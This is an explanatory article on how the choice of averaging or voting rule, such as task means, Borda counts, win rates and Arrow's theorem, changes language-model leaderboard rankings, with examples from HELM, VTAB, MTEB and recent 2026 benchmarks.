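Ties can break the equivalence, because people count them differently. Stanford University's HELM, a family of leaderboards for language models, made mean win rate popular. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) defines it as how often a model gets a better score than another, so a tie is a win for neither. Gordienko and colleagues count a tie as a win for both, and a third option is to count it as half a win for each.

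How ties are counted matters on nearly solved tasks. On VTAB's dSprites location task, 14 of 18 methods tied at 100.0, so each beat only four others. Their win rate on that task would be 4/17, or 24%, under HELM's definition, and 100% if a tie counted as a win for both methods. A method in 15th place would have 18% in either case, so it would trail them by 6 points under the first rule and 82 under the second.

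### What ranks gain and lose

Ranks can be averaged across tasks that don't share a unit. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, give an example with three systems and six tasks on different scales, where lower scores are better. The scores on the third task are 10, 13 and 15, and no score on the other five exceeds 5. System A has the lowest total, 16.72 against 20.23 for system C, because it does well on the third task. But C comes first on three tasks and has the best average rank. If the third task were measured in a unit ten times as large, C would also have the lowest total, and the ranks would not change.

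For the same reason, a ranking is the same whether people report accuracies, error rates or log-odds. Outliers don't distort it either, since a score of 50 on James Bond counts for no more than one just above the runner-up's.

Colombo and colleagues tested this robustness in simulations with 20 systems and 20 tasks, by replacing some tasks with ones that ranked the systems in reverse. When the systems were ranked by mean score, two to five reversed tasks, depending on the setting, were enough to put more than three quarters of all pairs of systems in the wrong order. With a Borda count applied first to the questions within each task and then across tasks, it took ten or eleven. The comparison somewhat favours ranks, because the reversed tasks usually spread the systems further apart than the other tasks did, which gives them extra weight in a mean but not in a Borda count.

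The drawback of rank-based rules is that they count a lead of 0.1 points as much as a lead of 30. In the ten-task example from the first section, one model led the other by a point on nine tasks and trailed by 20 on the tenth. Every rank-based rule puts that model first when only the two are compared, although it would complete 11 fewer of the company's 1,000 jobs. Small leads may also be due to chance. HELM Lite uses at most 1,000 questions per task, so a lead of 0.1 points can be a difference of one answer.

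With many models, ranks also implicitly give more weight to a point where scores are crowded together. If ten models score between 80 and 81 on a task, one extra point there can move a model up ten places, but if no other model scores between 81 and 95, rising from 81 to 94 doesn't change its rank.

### Other ways to count the votes

Researchers can treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, and borrow rules from election theory. Colombo and colleagues' ideal is the Kemeny consensus, the overall order with the fewest disagreements with the task rankings. Each pair of models counts as one disagreement for every task that has the pair in the opposite order. In the five-task example, the order A, B, C has four disagreements, because B ranks above A on two tasks and C ranks above A on two. The order B, A, C has five, so the Kemeny consensus puts A first.

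Three models can be ordered in six ways and ten models in more than 3.6 million, and no known method quickly finds the order with the fewest disagreements in every case. Colombo and colleagues therefore used the Borda count as an approximation. It has a weak guarantee, which is that its order has at most five times the minimum number of disagreements. Even in this small example, it puts a different model first than the best order does.

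Rofin and colleagues' *Vote'n'Rank* includes several rules that need less computation. Here they are applied to the same five tasks.

| Rule | What it rewards | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Dowdall | Places worth 1, 1/2 and 1/3 point | 3.67 | 3.5 | 2 | A |
| Threshold | Few last places | 2 | 0 | 3 | B |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten on most tasks, minus rivals lost to | 2 | 0 | −2 | A |
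| Minimax | A small worst defeat, in tasks lost | 0 | 3 | 5 | A |

A is also the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each rival on a majority of tasks. The Baldwin, Copeland and minimax rules always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one. Rofin and colleagues suggest the threshold rule for avoiding bad results, plurality for people who care only about which model is best on each task, and Borda or Dowdall for people who care about every place in the ranking.

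Some of these rules are good at picking a winner but poor at ranking the rest. On SuperGLUE, Rofin and colleagues found that plurality and minimax each left 17 of 22 systems tied with another. Copeland and minimax have an advantage when scores are missing, because they can compare two models on the tasks where both have scores.

One can also search for task weights that make a system a Condorcet winner, instead of choosing the weights in advance. Rofin and colleagues used linear programming to look for weights under which a system would lose to no rival, and found them for 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE. The language model T5, for example, is unbeaten if two reading tasks, BoolQ and MultiRC, get half the weight each and the others get none. Each of the other 12 systems loses to at least one rival however the tasks are weighted.

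### The third model

Suppose only A and B are on the leaderboard. A beats B on three tasks out of five, so A wins the Borda count by 3 to 2. Then C joins and comes last on the three tasks A won, and between B and A on the other two.

| | Tasks 1–3 | Tasks 4–5 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B now wins by 7 to 6, although neither A nor B has changed. Both gain a point for beating C on each of the first three tasks, but only B beats C on the last two.

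Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found an example of this in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, using HELM's results for 37 models ranked by mean win rate over 16 groups of tests. The top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether a weaker model, Cohere Medium, was in the table.

Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common because developers often release a model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest one but do slightly worse on everything, so the largest beats them on every task, while rival models beat the smaller versions on only some tasks.

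A developer could exploit this by submitting near-copies of its model, each making one more mistake per task. Suppose A beats B on nine tasks out of ten. With k slightly weaker copies of B in the table, A scores 9(k + 1) points and B scores 9k + (k + 1). With eight copies, they tie at 81 points, and with nine copies, B wins 91 to 90.

Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding a system to a leaderboard changes the order of the systems already on it. They started with two random systems and added the others one at a time. Under the task mean, an added system never changes the order of the others. As the GLUE leaderboard grew to 30 systems, the order changed about 8 times on average under the Borda count and 2.8 times under Copeland. For SuperGLUE, with 22 systems, the figures were 5.4 and 0.9.

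Letting C affect the result has some merit. B leads A by 24 and 11 points on tasks 4 and 5, wide enough gaps for another model to score in between. A leads B by only 3, 1 and 6 points on the first three tasks, and C doesn't score between them on any of these. The Borda count therefore recovers a little of the information about distances that is lost when scores are converted to ranks. But it measures distance by the number of models in between, which depends on which models were submitted.

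### Arrow's theorem

No clever counting rule can remove every problem of this kind. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates and at least two voters, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of rankings.
- It always returns a consistent overall order.
- If every voter prefers A to B, so does the overall order.
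- No single voter always decides the outcome.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank A against B.

The Borda count and mean win rate fail the last condition, as the third model showed. Deciding each pair by majority satisfies it but can violate the second. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM's results on the formal logic questions in MMLU, where the voters are three measurements of each model instead of tasks.

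| Measurement | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Short output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measurements, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. These majority results form a cycle, so no ranking of the three models can agree with all of them. *Beyond Arrow* reports such cycles in most of MMLU's 57 subjects.

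Average ranks avoid the cycles, but a third model can again change the order of two others. In one history subject, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 and between those two in speed, put GPT-3.5 ahead. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to the task mean, because the mean uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as the rankings. Averaging those gaps requires assuming that a point on one task is comparable to a point on another, an assumption that ranks were meant to avoid.

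Zhang and Hardt (2024) built on the theorem to describe a trade-off between diversity and sensitivity. The more the tasks' rankings of the models differ, the more easily irrelevant changes can alter the overall ranking. In the five-task example, adding C could reverse the order of A and B only because some tasks ranked A higher and others ranked B higher. If A had beaten B on every task, A would have a higher Borda count than B whatever other models joined. If all the tasks ranked the models identically, the leaderboard would be stable, but one task would be enough to produce it.

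*Beyond Arrow* tries to avoid the problem by dropping the first condition. Real measurements don't produce every conceivable combination of rankings, since more accurate models, for example, tend to be slower. The paper proves that majority voting gives well-behaved rankings under any of three restrictions. The easiest to picture is single-peakedness, which means the models can be arranged in a line so that each voter ranks one model first and, on each side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. For seven selected models and a few measures of accuracy and speed, the rankings were single-peaked on MMLU's business ethics subject but not on abstract algebra.

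Single-peaked rankings help majority voting, but not the Borda count. The rankings in the five-task example are single-peaked when the models are ordered A, B, C. A majority ranks A first with or without C, but the Borda winner still depends on whether C is included.

### How hard it is to rig each rule

Developers can raise a model's scores by training it on a benchmark's questions. In a study of leaderboard rigging, Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest number of tasks each model would need to be trained on in this way to reach first place. They used HELM's results for MMLU and the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

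| Rule | MMLU: median number of subjects needed | MMLU: models needing five or fewer | BIG-Bench Hard: median number of tasks needed | BIG-Bench Hard: models needing five or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task mean | 16 of 57 | 14% | 13 of 24 | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 | 9% | 12 | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 5% | 12 | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 5% | 22 | 0.49% |

MMLU had 22 models and BIG-Bench Hard had 4,507. Pairwise majority here means that the model wins or ties on at least half the tasks against each rival.

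Mean win rate is hard to rig because a leader wins nearly all its comparisons, and training on one task can't make up for losses on another. Suppose a middling model wins half its comparisons on each of 24 tasks, and the leader wins 95%. If training on k tasks gives the model every win on those tasks, its mean win rate rises to 0.5 + k/48, so it must train on 22 tasks to catch up. Under the median, 12 high scores out of 24 are always enough, because Gordienko and colleagues take the higher of the two middle scores.

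The calculation assumes that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it, leaves its other scores unchanged and has no effect on rivals. These assumptions favour the cheating developer, and the first one also widens the difference between the rules. Suppose a model scores 45 on every task and the leader averages 70. To match the leader's task mean, the model would have to train on 11 of 24 tasks if training gave it perfect scores, but on 20 if training raised its scores only to 75. Under mean win rate, it would need the same number of tasks in both cases, as long as 75 was enough to win each trained task.

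The medians in the table also describe typical models, most of which have no realistic chance of coming first. The temptation to cheat matters most near the top, where the rules differ less. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could take first place under the task mean by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 under mean win rate and about 15 under pairwise majority.

Mean win rate is the hardest of the four rules to cheat by training, but adding near-copies of a model can distort it, though they have no effect on a task mean. Gordienko and colleagues partly checked for related models on BIG-Bench Hard by keeping only the best model from each of 718 accounts, and the typical number of tasks needed hardly changed. This shows that the training results don't depend on duplicates, but it doesn't test whether someone could win by adding them.

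### Which leaderboards use these rules

HELM no longer relies on mean win rate for its newer leaderboards. Liang and colleagues chose it in 2023 because HELM's tests use different metrics, and they regarded averaging those as "dubious semantically". They acknowledged that a win rate can't be interpreted without knowing which other models were compared. In 2025, HELM Capabilities switched to the mean score. According to Gordienko and colleagues, it did so because win rates depend on the other models and are sensitive to small differences in scores.

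Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, also used mean scores for HELM Long Context in September 2025 and HELM Arabic that December. According to its *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.

The switch away from win rates made unequal score ranges matter again. On HotPotQA, one of the five tasks in HELM Long Context, models answer questions about a collection of passages and score from 0.35 to 0.70. Scores for summarising novels run only from 0.110 to 0.176, so that task has much less influence on the mean. Llama 4 Scout had the highest summarisation score but came eighth overall.

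When the models are ranked by mean win rate on the same published scores, with a tie counted as half a win, GPT-4.1 stays first, but GPT-4.1 mini drops from second to fifth and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second. The mean scores of these last two differ only slightly (0.530 and 0.519), and each task has only 100 questions, so neither order is reliable.

MTEB tests embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. Its scoring has moved towards ranks. *MMTEB* (2025), which describes the multilingual version, ranks models by Borda count and also reports the task mean and an average weighted by category. It uses the "tournament" variant of Borda count, which gives each tied model half a point. *LGAI-EMBEDDING-Preview Technical Report* (2025) follows the same procedure for the English version.

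*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) warns that rankings on such benchmarks depend critically on how people combine the scores. One reason is that a Borda count doesn't adjust for groups of unequal size. Each of the 41 tasks in the English version of MTEB gets one vote, so retrieval, with ten tasks, has ten times as many votes as summarisation, which has one task. Rofin and colleagues' framework can give each group equal weight, as a macro-average does, by dividing one vote equally among the group's tasks.

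Some leaderboards publish both how often a model wins and by how much, so readers can see which accounts for its lead. For example, fev-bench lists a win rate next to its skill score.

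## How much the choice of average changes rankings

Two averages can easily give different winners in a small made-up table. Finding out how often this happens on real benchmarks requires ranking the same models in several ways, as Zhai and colleagues did in 2019 for VTAB's 18 methods and 19 tasks.

Each method had three results per task, from repeated runs. For every combination of method and task, the researchers drew one of the three at random. They then ranked the methods by task mean and by each alternative, and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the tau values. Both rankings always used the same draw, so any disagreement came from the scoring rule, not from differences between runs.

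The table below also converts each tau into the average number of pairs, out of 153, that the two rankings put in opposite order.

| Alternative to the task mean | Tau, 1,000 examples | Pairs reversed | Tau, full data | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-average over groups | 0.969 | 2.4 | 0.991 | 0.7 |
| Macro-average over image collections | 0.959 | 3.1 | 0.978 | 1.7 |
| Geometric mean | 0.951 | 3.7 | 0.973 | 2.1 |
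| Elimination ranking | 0.930 | 5.4 | 0.929 | 5.4 |
| Balduzzi and colleagues' weights | 0.891 | 8.3 | 0.950 | 3.8 |
| Binned average rank | 0.877 | 9.4 | 0.957 | 3.3 |
| Average rank | 0.873 | 9.7 | 0.925 | 5.7 |

Zhai and colleagues concluded that the task mean was "a fairly robust metric" for VTAB. They kept it because it is easy to interpret and each method's score can be calculated independently of the other methods.

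### Why high agreement is weak reassurance

The 18 methods differ so much in quality that almost any sensible rule would have a high tau. With 1,000 examples, the methods fall into three tiers, with task means of 31.9 to 44.0 for the weakest seven, 50.8 to 59.5 for the next five, and 61.6 to 67.5 for the best six. Of the 153 pairs of methods, 107 span different tiers, so a rule that kept the tiers in order but shuffled the methods at random within each would still have an average tau of 0.70. Zhai and colleagues make a similar point about ranking the methods on only a few tasks. They say the ranking is robust because the methods are so diverse, and that distinctions between similar models may be less reliable.

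Tau also doesn't show whether an alternative changes the winner. The geometric mean has a high tau but puts labels with Exemplar first instead of labels with rotated images. Average rank has a much lower tau but keeps labels with rotated images first, with an average rank of 3.2 compared with 3.9 for labels with Exemplar.

The researchers also searched for sets of five tasks that would reproduce the full ranking. The best set for 1,000 examples was Clevr-Count, DMLab, Pets, Camelyon and Sun397. Its tau of 0.965 is higher than the geometric mean's, although it leaves out 14 of the 19 tasks. On those five tasks, labels with Exemplar averages 60.1 and labels with rotated images 59.7, so even this set puts a different method first than the full ranking does.

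These leads are so small that a careful reader would call the two methods tied.

### Recent leaderboards under several averages

Several benchmarks from 2026 include similar checks. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on long texts. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of three category averages: basic operations such as finding a passage, applied tasks such as understanding code, and two existing long-document tests. In the first two categories, each score summarises results on texts of increasing length, up to either 128,000 or 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

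The next table compares variants of the score with the standard ranking for texts up to 128,000 tokens. The tau in the last row is calculated from the published ranks.

| Change to the score | Tau | Largest move |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the three categories | 0.988 | 2 places |
| Arithmetic mean of the three categories | 0.975 | 3 places |
| Lowest of the three categories | 0.809 | 7 places |
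| Harmonic mean without the retrieval test | 0.926 | 6 places |
| Harmonic mean without the third category | 0.877 | 6 places |
| Harmonic mean with texts up to 1 million tokens | 0.88 | 4 places |

Replacing the harmonic mean with the arithmetic mean reverses the order of only 4 of the 325 pairs of models. Including longer texts reverses 19 pairs and changes the winner. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads Claude Opus 4.6 77.8 to 77.1 on texts up to 128,000 tokens, but trails 68.5 to 70.5 when the range extends to 1 million. The 95% confidence intervals are typically 1–2 points, so the 0.7-point lead could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 drops from fourth place to eighth because its scores fall much faster as the texts get longer.

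The three averages could differ only slightly, because each category score was already an arithmetic mean and only the last step varied. Taking the lowest category score has a much larger effect because it ignores the other two scores.

*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use software tools in long financial tasks, averages several metrics to score each model. Replacing the average with a median produced a ranking with a tau of 0.974 against the published one. Giving equal weight to the metrics computed by an algorithm and those supplied by an AI judge produced the same tau. Both changes kept the same three models in the top three and the same five in the top five. This is better evidence about the top of the ranking than tau alone, although the order within the top three could still have changed.

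Sassella and colleagues ranked their models by average rank as well as average accuracy, with similar results. EngGPT2 led the other Italian models by more than 15 points in average accuracy, and using a different kind of average is unlikely to overturn a lead that large.

#### Why the averages tend to agree

Switching to a different average can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on at least one task. The choice of average can therefore affect the overall ranking less when the tasks rank the models similarly.

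In many benchmarks, most tasks measure much the same thing, so different averages should give similar rankings. For example, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that a single principal component, which is a weighted sum of the task scores, captured 95% of the variance. Agreement between averages depends on the models and tasks, and isn't evidence that any of the averages is good.

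The choice of average can change rankings more when a few scores are far larger than the rest, as on Atari games. Dehghani and colleagues compared seven reinforcement-learning programs on 46 of these games and found that ranking them by mean score gave a different order from ranking them by median score.

Some comparisons find agreement because the rules are nearly the same rule. *DashArena* (2026) tests how well eight language models build interactive data dashboards, using a judge model that picks the better of two dashboards. It ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength b and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

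1/(1 + e^(−(bi − bj)))

Ranking the models by average win rate instead gave the same order, as did Thurstone–Mosteller, a variant of Bradley–Terry with a slightly different curve.

This agreement was almost guaranteed. Shchur and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry strengths always give the same order as average win rates when every model meets every other on every task. The fitted strengths make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number, and a stronger model has a better chance against every opponent, so it must also have more wins. *DashArena* nearly meets this condition, since its ranking uses 3,325 of the 3,360 possible comparisons (28 pairs of models on 120 tasks). Comparing win rates with a rule that accounts for the size of each win would have been more informative.

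### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks can change a ranking more than the choice of average does. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models by mean score on every possible subset of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orders for the top three.

The number of winners somewhat overstates the instability, because one model might win most of the subsets and the other five only a few. Many of the models were also variations on the same design, with different activation functions or ways of normalising, so their scores may have been much closer together than those of VTAB's 18 methods. Dropping half the tasks raises the weight of four tasks from 12.5% to 25% each and cuts the other four to zero, a much larger change than macro-averaging over groups causes in VTAB.

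Smaller changes to the set of tasks can also change which model ranks first. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, Dehghani and colleagues list four cases in which they left out a single task, and the winner changed in two of them. On VTAB, dropping any one task doesn't change the leader under the task mean, but dropping the two of its 19 tasks that use the dSprites image collection puts the labels-with-Exemplar method ahead by 0.15 points. In Shavrina and Malykh's recalculation of SuperGLUE, the apparent change of leader also came from adding two tests, not from the new averages.

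*DashArena* measures the same effect with random samples of its 120 tasks. The average tau between a sample's ranking and the full ranking was 0.810 with 25 tasks, 0.867 with 50 and 0.945 with 100. All 300 samples of 100 tasks had the same winner and the same top three as the full benchmark. This doesn't show that 100 new tasks would give the same winner, because each of those samples contains five sixths of the benchmark's tasks.

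How researchers run the tests can affect rankings as much as the choice of average. When Zhai and colleagues searched much more widely for good training settings, labels with Exemplar came first under the ordinary task mean, by 72.7 to 71.5. After Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompts, answer extraction and other settings of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. In an extreme case, a benchmark's software stopped each answer at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it had given any answer. Correcting the fault raised its score by 85.9 points.

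### The Oslo study

In October 2026, Qian and colleagues at the University of Oslo compared ways of averaging scores, along with six other choices that evaluators make, such as how to phrase the questions. They used 26 language models with 2 billion parameters each. The models had the same design and training procedure and differed only in their training text, which was in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They tested each model at 11 points in its training, on a total of 80 tasks.

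The researchers judged each combination of choices, or setup, by three properties of the scores it produced:

- **Monotonicity.** A model's score should rise as its training continues. The measure is the rank correlation between the amount of training and the score.
- **Non-randomness.** The best model's final score should be far above chance. The measure is its distance from the chance level, divided by the typical fluctuation of a model's score over its last five saved versions.
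- **Ranking consistency.** The order of the models should not keep changing. The measure is the average Kendall's tau between the rankings at successive points in the second half of training.

To isolate the effect of one choice, they compared pairs of setups that were otherwise identical and counted which one did better on each measure. Task means did better than macro-averages over task categories, such as translation or reading comprehension, in 56% of these comparisons. But the macro-average did better for French, and on the Norwegian tasks that require written answers, it did better in 98% of the comparisons on non-randomness but only 29% on monotonicity.

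No rescaling method was consistently best either. The study compared chance correction, min-max, z-scores and raw scores. The four hardly differed when the task score was the probability a model gave to the correct answer. When it was accuracy, chance correction and raw scores did clearly better than min-max and z-scores, possibly because small models often score near chance, where min-max and z-scores mostly amplify noise.

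These differences are small compared with the effect of other choices, such as whether to score models by accuracy or by the probability of the correct answer. The researchers combined the three measures into an overall score from 0 to 1. Setups with task means averaged 0.51 and those with category means 0.50, while the four kinds of rescaling ranged from 0.47 to 0.53. Setups that used the probability of the correct answer averaged 0.77, and those that used accuracy averaged 0.38.

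#### The reversed ranking

In the study's most striking result, two setups rank six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, with 12 of the 15 pairs of models reversed (a tau of −0.6). The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, comes first in one ranking and last in the other. A developer choosing training text for a larger model could draw opposite conclusions from the two rankings.

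The reversal can't be attributed to averaging, because the setups differ in five ways.

| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Chance correction | Z-scores |
| Averaging | Over categories | Over tasks |
| Question format | The model scores each full answer | The model picks a letter |
| Adjustment for answer length | None | Per character |
| Task score | Accuracy | Probability of the correct answer |

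Only the first two of the five choices concern how scores are combined. The other three change the task scores themselves, and the study found that two of these, the question format and the kind of task score, had much larger effects. Setup B also asks the models to pick a letter, which was the least informative of the three formats for models of this size. Measuring how much averaging contributed would require changing the five choices one at a time, preferably in more than one order, because the effect of rescaling depends on the task score.

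### Finding a criterion outside the scores

None of these comparisons can show which average is right. Two averages can agree and still both be misleading, for instance because the tasks are unrepresentative. The scores also can't show which of two conflicting averages to prefer, since both are calculated from the same scores and differ only in the kinds of performance they favour. A measure such as HARMONY can show that an overall accuracy hides uneven results, but not which average should replace it.

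Qian and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the best setup, and they treat their three measures as a stand-in for a useful score. A setup could do well on all three while measuring only a narrow ability. Ranking consistency is especially easy to satisfy, since listing the models alphabetically would give a perfect result.

Non-randomness can also rise without any gain in information. The researchers asked each question with several prompts, then scored each model by its best result and by its average. The best result gave higher non-randomness in 80% of comparisons. But the best of several results is higher than their average even when a model is guessing, and the formula's chance level assumes a single prompt.

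#### Predicting results on new tasks

A stronger test is whether a ranking predicts how models will do on tasks that were not used to produce it. Zhai and colleagues used this idea to compare benchmarks, and they report that methods ranked highly on VTAB are more likely to do well on new tasks than methods ranked highly on the Visual Decathlon. To compare averages in the same way, one could hide some of the tasks, rank the models on the rest by each average, and check which ranking best predicts the hidden results.

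Suppose we hide one of VTAB's 19 tasks at a time, see which of its two leading methods has the higher average on the other 18, and predict that this method will also win the hidden task. The two methods tie on Pets, which leaves 18 predictions. With the task mean, the method that uses labels with rotated images always leads, and 13 predictions are correct. With the geometric mean, only two are correct.

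That result makes the geometric mean look much worse than it is. The two methods have almost the same geometric mean, so hiding a task that favours one of them can put the other ahead, and the other then loses on the hidden task. A fair test would compare many pairs of models and hide more tasks at a time.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. It could support a large test of how the choice of average changes rankings, but they used it to compare fitted ability scales with simpler methods, not to compare averages of task scores. In each of 20 trials, they fitted the scales to 55 models, then used each method to predict the other ten models' accuracy on unseen tasks from a few of their answers.

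A scale that rated each model on several abilities predicted accuracy on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points after 16 well-chosen questions, and less than 6 points after 128. It did better than a scale with a single ability, which suggests that one number per model loses information that matters for new tasks. With 1,024 questions, a separate regression for each task did better still. The test is easier than it sounds, because the 163 tasks come from 27 benchmarks and the researchers split them at random. An "unseen" task may closely resemble tasks the methods had seen.

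In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel (2026) proposes replacing the average score for AI agents with a measure of predictive validity, the correlation between ranks on the tested tasks and ranks on new kinds of tasks. Patel cites competitions in which the ranking changed between the public test and a hidden one, but says the existing evidence is too thin to confirm the proposal and ends the paper with a plan for a pilot study.

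Even a prediction test requires a value judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good prediction. If new tasks follow the pattern of the ten-task example in the first section, model A will narrowly win nine out of ten, but model B will have the higher average score. Rank-based rules will therefore do better on a test that counts correctly predicted wins, while the task mean will do better on one that adds up points.

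#### Users' choices and other purposes

Agreement with people's preferences is another criterion for choosing an average. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) has language models rank one another's answers, combines the rankings with several voting rules, and compares the results with human rankings. On a set of short programming problems, the lower quartile of tau with the human ranking ranged from −0.2 to 0.4, depending on the rule. However, the rules combined several judges' opinions of the same answers, and a rule that is good at that may not be good at combining scores from different tasks.

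Researchers could test averages of task scores by having people try two models on their own work, without knowing which is which, and recording which one they prefer. The best average would be the one whose ranking predicts the most choices. The result would depend on who took part, since programmers and translators need different things.

Benchmark operators may also care about properties unrelated to predictive accuracy, such as resistance to cheating, which Gordienko and colleagues measured.
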